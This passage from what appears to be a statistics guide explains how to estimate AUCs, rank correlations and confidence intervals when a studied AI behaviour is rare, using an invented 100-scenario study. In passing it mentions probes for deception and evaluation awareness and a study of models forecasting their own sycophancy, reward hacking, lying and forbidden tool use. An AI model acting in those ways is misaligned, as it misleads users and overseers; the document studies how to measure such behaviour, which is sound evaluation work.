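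Pooling transcripts to make up for a shortage of models mixes two relations, one between models and one between the transcripts of a single model, and these can differ in size or even in sign. Sixteen models with 100 transcripts each make 1,600 rows, and a correlation over all the rows will have a tiny P value. But if a judge scores talkative models higher and talkative models also misbehave more, the pooled correlation may be strong even though the judge's scores don't separate bad transcripts from good ones by the same model. With one point for each of the 16 models in Bloom's benchmarks, the minimum detectable rho under the formula is about 0.7.

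## AUC estimates with few high-outcome cases

In the hypothetical study of 100 scenarios, the AUC compares the 8 high-outcome cases with the other 92, and nearly all its uncertainty comes from having only 8 high-outcome cases. Doubling the number of scenarios by adding ones that never elicit the behaviour would add almost no precision.

The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, the researcher picks a threshold on the predictor, flags every scenario above it, and plots the share of high-outcome cases flagged against the share of other scenarios flagged, repeating this for every possible threshold. A low threshold flags all the high-outcome cases but also most of the other scenarios, while a high threshold flags few of either. A predictor unrelated to the outcome has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC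 of 1.

### Counting ordered pairs

The AUC equals the chance that a random high-outcome case scores higher than a random other case, with a tie counting as half, so an analyst can compute it by counting pairs. Suppose three high-outcome cases have forecasts of 90%, 60% and 30%, and four others have forecasts of 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. There are 12 pairs with one case from each group. The 90% forecast is higher than all four others, for 4 points. The 60% forecast is higher than three and ties with one, for 3.5 points, and the 30% forecast is higher than two, for 2 points. The total is 9.5 out of 12, so the AUC is 0.79.

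The total of 9.5 is the Mann-Whitney statistic $U$, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to test whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. With $n_1$ high-outcome cases and $n_0$ other items,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}$$

Larger samples call for a shortcut. When all the scenarios are ranked from lowest forecast to highest, the three high-outcome scenarios have ranks 3, 5.5 and 7, which sum to 15.5. Subtracting the smallest sum that three ranks can have, 1 + 2 + 3, gives 9.5 again. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains this equivalence to radiologists and stresses that it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

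In the invented study, suppose the model's forecasts have no ties and rank the 8 high-outcome scenarios 1, 3, 7, 12, 19, 28, 45 and 68 out of 100. The numbers of other scenarios ranked above them are 0, 1, 4, 8, 14, 22, 38 and 60. So 147 of the 8 × 92 = 736 pairs are in the wrong order, which gives an AUC of 0.80.

Each high-outcome scenario belongs to 92 of the 736 pairs, or one eighth of them. Moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would therefore change the AUC by 0.125, whereas the same move for one of the other 92 scenarios would change it by only 0.011. The high-outcome scenario in 68th place has a large influence on the result. The AUC would be 0.88 if the model had given it the highest forecast, and 0.86 if it had been left out. Leaving out the high-outcome scenario in first place instead would lower the AUC to 0.77.

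### The Hanley-McNeil standard error

The 736 pairs aren't independent, because each scenario appears in many of them, so the standard error of 0.015 calculated for independent pairs is too small. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal, and the AUC was 0.893. Treating the 2,958 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.006, but the correct figure was 0.032.

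Their formula, with $A$ for the AUC, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

If the pairs were independent, only the first term, $A(1-A)$, would remain. The other two terms correct for pairs that share an item. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random high-outcome cases both score higher than the same ordinary item. If the two comparisons were unrelated, that chance would be $A^2$, so $Q_1 - A^2$ measures how much sharing an ordinary item makes comparisons agree. $Q_2$ is the chance that one high-outcome case scores higher than two random ordinary items, and $Q_2 - A^2$ measures the effect of sharing a high-outcome case. When scores can tie, *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) counts a tie in one of the two comparisons as a half and a tie in both as a quarter.

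An analyst can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the data, but at the planning stage there are no data yet. Hanley and McNeil therefore suggest two approximations that depend only on the AUC:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUC of A = 0.8, the Hanley-McNeil formula uses Q1 = A/(2 − A) = 0.667 and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A) = 0.711. With 8 high-outcome cases and 92 others, the three terms in the numerator of the variance are A(1 − A) = 0.16, 7 × (Q1 − A²) = 0.19 and 91 × (Q2 − A²) = 6.47. Dividing their sum by 8 × 92 gives a variance of 0.0093, so the standard error is 0.096. The 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.99, so the predictor could be anything from weak to nearly perfect.

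About 95% of that variance comes from the last term, for shared high-outcome cases. As $n_0$ grows, this term approaches $(Q_2 - A^2)/n_1$, so even unlimited scenarios without the behaviour would lower the standard error only from 0.096 to 0.094. If 50 of the 100 scenarios were high-outcome cases, the standard error would be 0.045 and the interval would run from 0.71 to 0.89. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 requires about 109 high-outcome cases if the number of other scenarios is unlimited. At a prevalence of 8%, it requires 113, which means writing about 1,400 scenarios.

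Large medical data sets have the same problem. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, compared 12 algorithms that predict events from hospital records. One task was to predict circulatory failure within eight hours, which happened in 0.86% of cases, or 45 out of about 5,200. The algorithms' average AUC was 0.792. For a single algorithm with that AUC, the standard error would be 0.040 and the confidence interval would be 0.71 to 0.87, despite the thousands of patients without circulatory failure.

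Pollet and McDermott excluded tasks with too few cases, using a rule of thumb for the standard error of an AUC:

$$\text{SE} \lesssim \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the smaller class. It gives 0.041 for 150 cases and 0.079 for 40. For the 8 cases in the invented study it gives 0.177, nearly twice the Hanley-McNeil figure. The two differ because the rule treats the data as $N$ separate pairs, with no item used twice, and assumes the worst case of an AUC of 0.5. Using every pair extracts more information. Pollet and McDermott call their rule a heuristic and warn against treating it as an exact interval, but for independent items it is also a true upper limit. The AUC is the average result over all the ways of matching each member of the smaller class with a different member of the larger one. The result of any single matching has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$,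 and averaging can't increase it. The rule is therefore safe for deciding which studies are large enough, though too pessimistic for an interval.

Hanley and McNeil's approximations for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are exact when the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions, with the high-outcome scores more spread out. They found that other distributions gave almost the same standard error. This holds for balanced samples. With 50 items in each group and an AUC of 0.8, the formula gives a standard error of 0.045, and normal distributions of equal spread give 0.044. But with 8 high-outcome items and 92 others, the formula gives 0.096 and the normal distributions give 0.081, so the shape of the scores matters more when one group is small. The formula seems mostly to overestimate the standard error. *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of evaluation metrics, reports a simulated 95% interval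 of 0.929 to 0.967 for an AUC of 0.95 at a prevalence of 1%, while the Hanley-McNeil formula gives 0.92 to 0.98. At an AUC of 0.65, the two intervals are nearly the same.

### Power with 8 cases and with 50

To test whether the forecasts carry any information, the researcher compares the AUC with 0.5. If the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes, the standard error with 8 high-outcome cases and 92 others is 0.107. An observed AUC must therefore reach 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.107, or 0.71, to be significant at the 5% level. If the true AUC is 0.7, which would make the forecasts moderately useful, power is 46%, so slightly more than half of such studies would miss the effect. With 50 cases of each kind, an observed AUC of 0.61 is significant, and power is 95%.

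| High-outcome cases | Other items | Standard error at an AUC of 0.8 | 95% interval | Power if the true AUC is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92 | 0.096 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 46% |
| 8 | Unlimited | 0.094 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 50% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.063 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 79% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 95% |
| 80 | 920 | 0.030 | 0.74 to 0.86 | Over 99% |

The invented study would have at least 80% power to detect a true AUC of about 0.8 or higher. With 50 cases of each kind, that minimum would fall to about 0.66. The rows for 100 items show how much a researcher could gain by deliberately including more high-outcome cases, if there is a way to find them.

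Comparing two predictors takes far more data than testing one against chance. Hanley and McNeil calculated that distinguishing an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 with 80% power would take 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each predictor. They assumed a one-sided test, which needs fewer cases than a two-sided one, and predictors tested on separate sets of cases.

### DeLong's method

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the method that most statistical software now uses to estimate the standard error of an AUC. The method works from the scores themselves, so it needs no assumption about their distribution.

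The analyst first gives each high-outcome case a value $V_i$, the share of other items that it scores higher than. Each other item gets a value $W_j$, the share of high-outcome cases that score higher than it does. Ties again count as half. The average of the $V_i$ is the AUC, and so is the average of the $W_j$. The variance of the AUC is then the sum of two ordinary variances of a mean, which *Identification of Separable OTUs for Multinomial Classification in Compositional Data Analysis* (2025) writes out as

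$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sum_i (V_i - A)^2}{n_1(n_1-1)} + \frac{\sum_j (W_j - A)^2}{n_0(n_0-1)}$$

In the invented study, the scenario ranked first has a $V$ of 1, and the one ranked 68th has a $V$ of 32/92, or 0.35. The eight values of $V$ contribute 0.0065 to the variance and the 92 values of $W$ contribute 0.0005, so the standard error is 0.084. This is between the standard errors for exponential and normal distributions, and it gives a confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.97.

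The disadvantage is that 93% of this variance comes from the spread of eight numbers, which is too few to estimate spread well. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two formulas on 40 data sets from drug discovery, in which a program tries to rank active compounds above inactive ones. The standard errors agreed closely, although the real ROC curves looked nothing like the theoretical ones. They disagreed most on the two data sets with the fewest active compounds, 8 and 16, and the paper suggests that the Hanley-McNeil formula may be more reliable in such cases. With so few cases, small choices in the software also matter. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025), which extends DeLong's test to a family of measures that includes both the AUC and Spearman's rho, divides by $n$ where the original divides by $n-1$. With 8 cases, this shrinks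 their contribution to the standard error by 6%.

With either formula, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly when the AUC is high and the sample is small. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates have a longer tail towards 0.5, especially as the true AUC approaches 1, so a symmetric interval sits too high. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* reports that, with 40 items and a true AUC of 0.9, three common nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 88% to 90%. An interval computed on the logit scale had coverage of 95% to 96%.

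The logit of an AUC is $\ln(A/(1-A))$, and it stretches the scale near 1 much as Fisher's transformation does for correlations. The analyst divides the standard error by $A(1-A)$, builds the interval on the logit scale and transforms both ends back, so the upper end can never exceed 1. For the invented study, with DeLong's standard error, this gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.92 instead of 0.64 to 0.97.

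Readers can make the same calculation for a published AUC that has no interval, as long as the paper reports the size of each class. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis, used the Hanley-McNeil formula and the logit scale to fill in missing standard errors. It cautions that these errors may be too small when several images come from one patient, and the same problem applies when several transcripts come from one template. The calculation is especially useful for probes that detect deception or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), where AUCs can be high and the behaviour hard to elicit. If a deception probe had an AUC of 0.95 on 20 deceptive transcripts and many honest ones, its interval would be 0.82 to 0.99. With 200 deceptive transcripts, it would be 0.92 to 0.97. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a paper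 reports only the total number of transcripts.

DeLong's method was designed to compare predictors on the same items. Suppose the researcher also has a probe, whose AUC on the 100 scenarios is 0.70, against 0.80 for the model's own forecasts. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. DeLong's version calculates the covariance from the same $V$ and $W$ values. The researcher can also get the variance of the difference directly, by subtracting one predictor's values from the other's, item by item, and putting the differences into the variance formula above.

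By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the two AUCs have standard errors of 0.107 and 0.096. If their errors were unrelated, the difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.144. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, because the same scenarios are hard for both predictors, it falls to 0.091. Either way, the difference is too uncertain to show which predictor is better. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80% power would take about 52 high-outcome cases if both predictors are tested on the same scenarios, which means roughly 650 scenarios at this prevalence. With separate scenarios, it would take about 130 high-outcome cases for each predictor.

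### When separation is perfect

Suppose the forecasts rank the 8 high-outcome scenarios first. Every $V$ and $W$ is then 1, so none differs from the average and DeLong's variance is zero. The bootstrap fails here as it does for a perfect rank correlation, and both methods return an interval from 1 to 1. The widely used R package pROC (Robin, Hainard and colleagues, *R/ci.auc.R*) issues a warning that such an interval "is always 1-1 and can be misleading".

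*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, a 2026 study of a blood test for sepsis, reports an AUC of exactly 1.000 in 53 patients and controls. These 53 people form 700 patient-control pairs, and a Wilson interval that treated all 700 as independent would run from 0.995 to 1.000. The study rejects this interval because the pairs share the same people. It instead uses 25 pairs, the most that can be formed without including anyone twice. If the true AUC were 0.887, the chance of ranking all 25 correctly would be $0.887^{25}$, or 5%, so 0.887 is a one-sided 95% lower bound.

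With 8 high-outcome cases there are only 8 such pairs, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.69. This bound is conservative because it ignores the remaining 728 pairs, but a perfect result still doesn't establish that the AUC is near 1.

The same result is overwhelming evidence that the forecasts are related to the behaviour. If they were unrelated, all of the about 186 billion ways to choose 8 places out of 100 would be equally likely, and only one of them gives perfect separation. Eight cases can therefore be enough to show that a relation exists, while its strength remains quite uncertain.

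### A high AUC and a useful flag

Even a precise AUC estimate may not be enough for a developer to decide whether to use a predictor as an alarm. The AUC compares one high-outcome case with one other item, as if the two were equally common, so it doesn't change with prevalence as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. But the share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value or precision, changes a great deal with prevalence.

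In the invented study, flagging the top 20 forecasts catches 5 of the 8 high-outcome scenarios and 15 of the other 92, so only 25% of the flags are correct. If half of all scenarios were high-outcome and the threshold caught the same share of each group as before, 79% of the flags would be correct, but the AUC would still be 0.80.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, makes this argument about tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offense if released before trial. The share of correct flags depends on the prevalence $\pi$ and on the likelihood ratio LR, which is the share of true cases flagged divided by the share of other cases flagged:

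$$\text{share of correct flags} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\dfrac{1}{\text{LR}}}$$

For an AUC of 0.70, Pollanen gives approximate shares of 70% at a prevalence of 50%, 25% at 10% and 10% at 3%. These figures are, if anything, high for the rare outcomes, because they imply a stricter threshold as prevalence falls. A single threshold that is right 70% of the time at a prevalence of 50% has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. By the formula, it would be right about 21% of the time at a prevalence of 10% and about 7% of the time at 3%.

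By the same formula, half of a tool's flags will be correct if its likelihood ratio is 11.5 at the invented study's prevalence of 8%, 32 at 3%, or 99 at 1%. Pollanen estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, on data from one Florida county where 17.3% of defendants were arrested again for a violent offense. About 47% of its flags there were correct, and at a prevalence of 3% the same ratio would give 12%. Rescaling the scores into better-calibrated probabilities doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the cases or the likelihood ratio at any threshold.

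How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reads each flagged transcript, one correct flag in four may be very useful, since that is about three times the 8% rate from picking transcripts at random. If a flag automatically ends a user's session, being wrong three times in four is probably unacceptable.

A precision-recall curve shows this trade-off directly by plotting precision against recall, the share of high-outcome cases caught, as the threshold falls. The area under it is usually computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each high-outcome case in the ranking. A useless predictor scores about 0.5 on the AUC at any prevalence, but its average precision is roughly the prevalence, here 0.08. Average precision also gives more weight than the AUC to the top of the ranking, where flags would fall. *To Predict or Not to Predict* (Khallaf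 and Sharoff, 2026) reports both areas in testing whether a text classifier's uncertainty identifies its mistakes.

Average precision is at least as noisy as the AUC when high-outcome cases are few. Suppose the model in the invented study had instead given its highest forecast to a scenario that it ranked near the bottom and that never produces the behaviour. Every high-outcome case would drop one place. The AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.79, but average precision would fall from 0.40 to 0.30 because it gives so much weight to the first few places. Precision at a single threshold is also uncertain. When 5 of 20 flags are correct, its Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%.

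## Skewed outcomes and ties

When most outcomes are zero, a rank correlation mainly measures how well the predictor orders the items with low outcomes, because they form most of the pairs. The AUC ignores the order of those items and measures only how often the high-outcome items rank above them. The same predictor can therefore score well on one statistic and poorly on the other.

### What the pairs compare

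The 100 scenarios in the invented study form 4,950 pairs. In 2,415 of these, neither scenario ever shows the behaviour, so there is no correct order for the predictor to match. The other 2,535 pairs divide very unevenly:

| Scenarios compared | Pairs | Share of the 2,535 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour never appears, and appears in under half the runs | 1,540 | 61% |
| Both in under half the runs | 231 | 9% |
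| A high-outcome case and any other scenario | 736 | 29% |
| Two high-outcome cases | 28 | 1% |

The 22 scenarios in the middle group can have only four different outcomes (one, two, three or four runs in ten), so at least 50 of their 231 pairs are also ties. More importantly, 70% of the usable pairs compare low outcomes with each other, so the result depends mostly on the 92 less serious scenarios, even if the researcher cares mostly about the 8 serious ones.

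### Midranks and tau-b

Tied items each get the average of the ranks the group occupies, called a midrank. The 70 scenarios without the behaviour occupy ranks 1 to 70, so each gets 35.5. Spearman's rho is then the Pearson correlation of the midranks.

The shortcut formula based on squared rank differences no longer works with ties. If the 22 scenarios in the middle group tie with one another, and so do the 8 high-outcome cases, the shortcut gives an average rho of 0.18 for forecasts unrelated to the outcomes, when the correct value is zero. Standard statistical software handles ties correctly, but code that ranks items by sorting them can make a different mistake, giving the 70 tied scenarios the ranks 1 to 70 in file order.

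For Kendall's tau, the usual correction is tau-b. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of pairs, $T_x$ is the number tied on the predictor, and $T_y$ is the number tied on the outcome. When there are no ties, it equals the ordinary tau.

The table below applies both measures to four hypothetical predictors, again with the outcomes in three tied groups of 70, 22 and 8. None of the predictors has ties, and where the order is random, the values are averages.

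| How the predictor orders the scenarios | AUC for the 8 | rho | tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 on top, the other 92 at random | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| The 22 above the 70, the 8 scattered at random | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| The 22 above the 70, the 8 at the very bottom | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The 8 above the 22, the 22 above the 70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A predictor that has no information about the serious scenarios gets a rho of 0.57, which many papers would report as a success. One that identifies all 8 of them gets 0.27. Tau-b is even slightly higher for the predictor that ranks all 8 at the bottom than for the one that ranks them all at the top. These correlations correctly measure agreement over the whole range of outcomes, but they should not be read as evidence about the high-outcome cases.

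The last row has a perfect order but a rho of only 0.80. The 70 scenarios without the behaviour are tied on outcome, but the predictor ranks them in some order, and this mismatch lowers rho.

### When the predictor has ties too

The limit of 0.80 applies only because the predictor has no ties. A predictor that gave one score to the 70 scenarios, a higher score to the 22 and the highest to the 8 would have a rho of 1. Its ranking contains no more information about the outcomes than the ranking in the last row, but its rho is higher because its ties match the ties in the outcomes.

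Judge models usually give whole-number ratings. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to having models rate words for properties such as familiarity, recommends using the model's token probabilities where they are available to average the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. This average is often a better measurement, but it breaks nearly all the ties between items. When the outcome is zero for most items, the average can therefore have a lower rho than the whole-number rating, even if it orders the items with nonzero outcomes better.

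Something similar may have happened in *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Russian-language benchmark POLLUX and judge models trained to score answers to it. Human experts scored each answer on a range of criteria, most of them on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. The researchers trained two sizes of judge, each in a version that writes its score as text and a version that outputs a real number. On tasks that the judges had not seen in training, the larger judge's average Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.63 when it wrote its scores and 0.59 when it output real numbers. The real-number version had a slightly lower mean absolute error (the average distance between the judge's score and the experts'), at 0.479 against 0.483. It had both the lowest error and the lowest correlation of the four judges. Broken ties could account for part of this, though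 the errors aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers compared real-number scores with the experts' mean and written scores with their most common rating.

Martynov and colleagues report correlations for each model and each type of task, but only the mean absolute error for single criteria. They explain that a three-point scale leaves many tied ranks in a small subsample, which lowers rho, makes it unstable and limits how high it can go. The limit isn't absolute, since a judge that copied the experts' scores exactly would still have a rho of 1, but ties do make rho unstable. On the criterion "absence of excessive repetitions", the experts' average score was 1.99 out of 2, so a correlation would depend on the few answers that lost points.

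Mean absolute error has the opposite weakness. On that criterion, a judge that gave every answer a 2 without reading it would be off by only about 0.01 on average, which looks excellent. For rare behaviours, readers need to consider error and correlation together, along with the error of a predictor that always gives the most common value.

Pooling the criteria removes many ties, but it changes what the correlation measures. Among the criteria scored from 0 to 2, average expert scores range from 0.09 for showing initiative to 1.99 for avoiding repetition. A judge can therefore get a fair correlation across criteria by knowing which ones usually score high, just as Bloom's judges could by recognising which behaviours show up strongly.

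### How rho depends on prevalence

If the outcome has only two values, rho and the AUC are the same measurement on different scales. To derive the link, suppose $n_1$ of the $n$ items have the high outcome, the other $n_0$ have the low one, and the predictor has no ties.

All the high-outcome cases share one midrank and all the other items share another, so the outcome's midranks are just a rescaled version of the values 1 and 0. Rescaling doesn't affect a Pearson correlation. Rho is therefore the Pearson correlation between the predictor's ranks and a column of ones and zeros, which for a share $p$ of ones equals

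$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \frac{\text{difference in mean rank}}{\text{standard deviation of the ranks}}$$

By the Mann-Whitney relation, the high-outcome cases have a mean rank of $n_0\,\text{AUC} + (n_1+1)/2$ and the others have a mean rank of $n_1(1-\text{AUC}) + (n_0+1)/2$. Subtracting gives $n(2\,\text{AUC}-1)/2$. The standard deviation of the ranks 1 to $n$ is close to $n/\sqrt{12}$. The $n$ cancels, leaving

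$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\;(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

The factor $2\,\text{AUC}-1$ is 0 for a predictor no better than chance and 1 for one that separates the two outcomes perfectly. The square-root factor is the highest rho possible at that prevalence.

| Prevalence | Highest possible rho | rho at an AUC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 8% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
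| 1% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Tau-b has a similar limit, with 2 instead of 3 under the square root, so it can't exceed about 0.38 at a prevalence of 8%.

Correlations from data with different prevalence aren't comparable unless the analyst first converts them. Suppose a researcher tests the same probe on two models, one that misbehaves in half the scenarios and one that does so in 5%. If the probe has an AUC of 0.8 on both, it separates scenarios with misbehaviour from those without equally well, but its rho is 0.52 on the first model and 0.23 on the second. A reader comparing only the correlations would conclude that the probe works less than half as well on the second model. Equal correlations can also correspond to different AUCs. A rho of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.67 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.82 at 8%.

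The AUC doesn't have this problem, but it can still change with the mix of items. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the AUC to test whether models are more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Its 12,000 factual questions have one, two, four or six correct answers. As that number rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48% to 62%, while its confidence, measured by agreement among its repeated answers, fell from 51% to 36%. A model that can produce several correct answers to a question doesn't keep giving the same one, so its correct answers get low confidence scores. Mixing the types of question lowered the AUC for most of the confidence measures. The same can happen in a behaviour study that mixes scenario types, if the predictor is higher on one type and the behaviour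 is more common on another.

### One test on two scales

Because the formula links rho and the AUC, a result with a two-valued outcome is equally significant whichever statistic is used. If the predictor is unrelated to the outcome, rho has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.1005 for 100 items. With 8 high-outcome cases and an AUC of 0.8, rho is 0.282, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Under the same assumption, the AUC has a standard error of 0.107, so 0.8 is also 2.8 standard errors above the chance value of 0.5. Both give a P value of about 0.005. Reporting a significant AUC alongside a significant rho for the same two-valued outcome therefore adds no evidence.

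The standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for an unrelated predictor holds however many ties there are. The earlier estimate ignored the 70 zeros, but its conclusion that the invented study could detect a rho of about 0.28 is therefore still a reasonable guide. The ties do change how strong a relation must be to produce a rho of that size. After a cut at one half, the AUC must be 0.8.

Ties are a bigger problem for confidence intervals. If the forecasts separated the 8 cases perfectly, rho would be 0.47, the highest value possible with these ties, but Bonett and Wright's formula would give an interval from 0.29 to 0.62. More than a third of that interval lies above the maximum. For a two-valued outcome, it is safer to calculate an interval for the AUC and convert its ends to rho. In the invented study, the AUC interval calculated on the logit scale, 0.59 to 0.92, converts to a rho interval of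 about 0.08 to 0.39.

### Pearson's correlation and extreme items

Pearson's correlation uses the outcomes themselves instead of their ranks. As *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains, Pearson's measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's measures whether they rise together and is more robust to outliers. With skewed outcomes, the outliers may be the cases of interest, so this robustness can be a drawback.

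Suppose the behaviour appears in 20% of runs in each of the 22 middle scenarios and in 70% of runs in each of the 8 high-outcome ones. The 8 account for 76% of the variance in the raw outcomes but only 31% of the variance in their midranks, so Pearson's correlation gives them much more weight than rho does. For forecasts spread evenly over the scale, Pearson's correlation is 0.43 for the predictor that ranks the 8 highest and orders the rest at random, 0.30 for the one that places the 8 at random, and −0.15 for the one that ranks them lowest. A researcher interested in serious cases would rank the three predictors in that order, but ranking them by rho gives a different order.

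But the same weighting means that a single item can determine the result. Suppose that, of 100 scenarios, 90 never produce the behaviour, nine produce it in one run out of ten, and one produces it every time. A model forecasts 90% for that last scenario and between 0 and 10% for the others, with no relation to their outcomes. Pearson's correlation is 0.91 and Spearman's is 0.06. Without the extreme scenario, both would be about zero. The 0.91 correctly describes these 100 points, but it is weak evidence that the model can forecast its own behaviour because it depends on one accurate forecast. A scatter plot would make this dependence obvious.

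Either correlation can be unreliable when the scores vary too little. Conde and colleagues suggest checking a model's ratings by presenting the same words in two different orders and correlating the results. They treat a correlation below 0.96 as a sign that earlier answers influence later ones, but add that it may also mean the ratings cover too small a range to distinguish the words reliably. The second explanation is worth considering whenever a behaviour is very rare.

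### Predicted and measured rates under both correlations

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger version of the invented study to test whether models can predict their own rates of behaviours such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. For nine evaluations and 12 model settings, they measured a rate in each of several conditions, then correlated the rates with predictions from 15 methods. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Each correlation covers between 7 and 33 conditions.

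The main measure is Pearson's correlation, averaged over evaluations and models. Models given only a description of the situation predicted their own rates with a correlation of 0.04. The correlation was 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but asking them the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave predictions that were just as good, at 0.28.

Blandfort and Pawar then recalculated the results with Spearman's correlation. No method's average correlation moved by more than 0.05, and none of their conclusions changed. Results for single evaluations moved much more. On an evaluation of factual knowledge, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.70 for a method that predicts each model's rates from the average rates of the other models, and rose from 0.09 to 0.29 for a method that asks the model to compare two sets of questions. These shifts partly cancel in an average over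 dozens of combinations of model and evaluation. A study with one model and one behaviour has no such average, so it should report both correlations and explain any large gap between them.

The researchers dropped nine of the 108 combinations because the model never showed the behaviour in any condition, which left no order to predict. This is the only workable choice for a correlation, but it excludes some of the best-behaved cases from the results, and eight of the nine involve frontier models.

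When a model gave the same prediction for every condition, the correlation was undefined and the researchers scored it as zero. This is fair for measuring whether predictions rank the conditions correctly, but it doesn't measure how far off they are. On PropensityBench, which tests whether agents under pressure use forbidden tools, models asked about themselves predicted almost no misuse in any condition. Their predictions were on average 42 percentage points too low, whereas a constant prediction of 0% would be nearly right for a model that almost never misbehaves.

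Blandfort and Pawar therefore report errors alongside correlations, and the two measures sometimes rank methods differently. Asking a model about itself gave a slightly smaller average error than asking about AI agents in general (25 points against 27), but also a lower correlation (0.04 against 0.16). Low guesses give a small average error when many of the true rates are low.

### Cutting a graded outcome in two

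An AUC requires a cut-off on the outcome, which discards information. With the cut-off at one half, the invented study treats a scenario where the behaviour appears in four runs out of ten the same as one where it never appears, and a scenario with five the same as one with ten. Of the 2,535 pairs in which at least one scenario shows the behaviour, the AUC uses only the 736 with one scenario on each side of the cut-off.

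How much power this loses depends on the predictor. Suppose each scenario has an underlying tendency to elicit the behaviour, these tendencies are normally distributed, and the forecasts are weakly related to them over the whole range. Then testing the 8 scenarios against the other 92 has about the same power as a rank correlation between the forecasts and the three outcome groups with half as many scenarios. Separating scenarios where the behaviour appears at least once from those where it never does would keep over 90% of the power. The 8-versus-92 split loses more because it cuts far out in the tail, where one of the two groups is tiny.

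If the forecasts separate serious scenarios from the rest but don't separate mild ones from harmless ones, the pairs discarded by cutting at one half contain mostly noise, and the cut can give the more powerful analysis. Power alone isn't enough to choose where to cut, so the researcher also has to decide which difference in behaviour matters.

The choice of cutoff also determines the number of high-outcome cases, which affects the precision of the AUC. If only 3 of the 8 high-outcome scenarios show the behaviour in at least eight runs out of ten, raising the cutoff to eight would leave 3 high-outcome cases.

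| Cut-off | High-outcome cases | Standard error at an AUC of 0.8 | Highest possible rho after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 run in 10 | 30 | 0.053 | 0.79 |
| At least 5 runs in 10 | 8 | 0.096 | 0.47 |
| At least 8 runs in 10 | 3 | 0.156 | 0.30 |

Bloom's cut-off of 7 out of 10 for a judge's severity score works the same way. A judge that gave every transcript one point less would rank the transcripts almost exactly as before, but every transcript that had scored 7 would fall below the cut-off. So the count of high-outcome cases depends on the judge's strictness as well as on the model's behaviour.

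Splitting outcomes at the median doesn't work here, because the median is zero and 70 scenarios tie with it. Median splits are common because they avoid the need to choose a cut-off and usually give two groups of similar size. But even where they work, whether an outcome counts as high depends on the sample, so the same transcript could be high in one study and low in another.

A researcher should fix the cut-off before seeing how the predictor performs. Someone who tries all three cut-offs in the table and reports the best one has roughly a one in eight chance of getting a significant result from useless forecasts, instead of the intended one in twenty. The chance would be slightly higher if the tests did not share scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar set a useful example by choosing their methods' settings on one part of the data, writing down what they expected to find, and then scoring the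 held-out part once. Three of their 13 expectations failed, and they report which.

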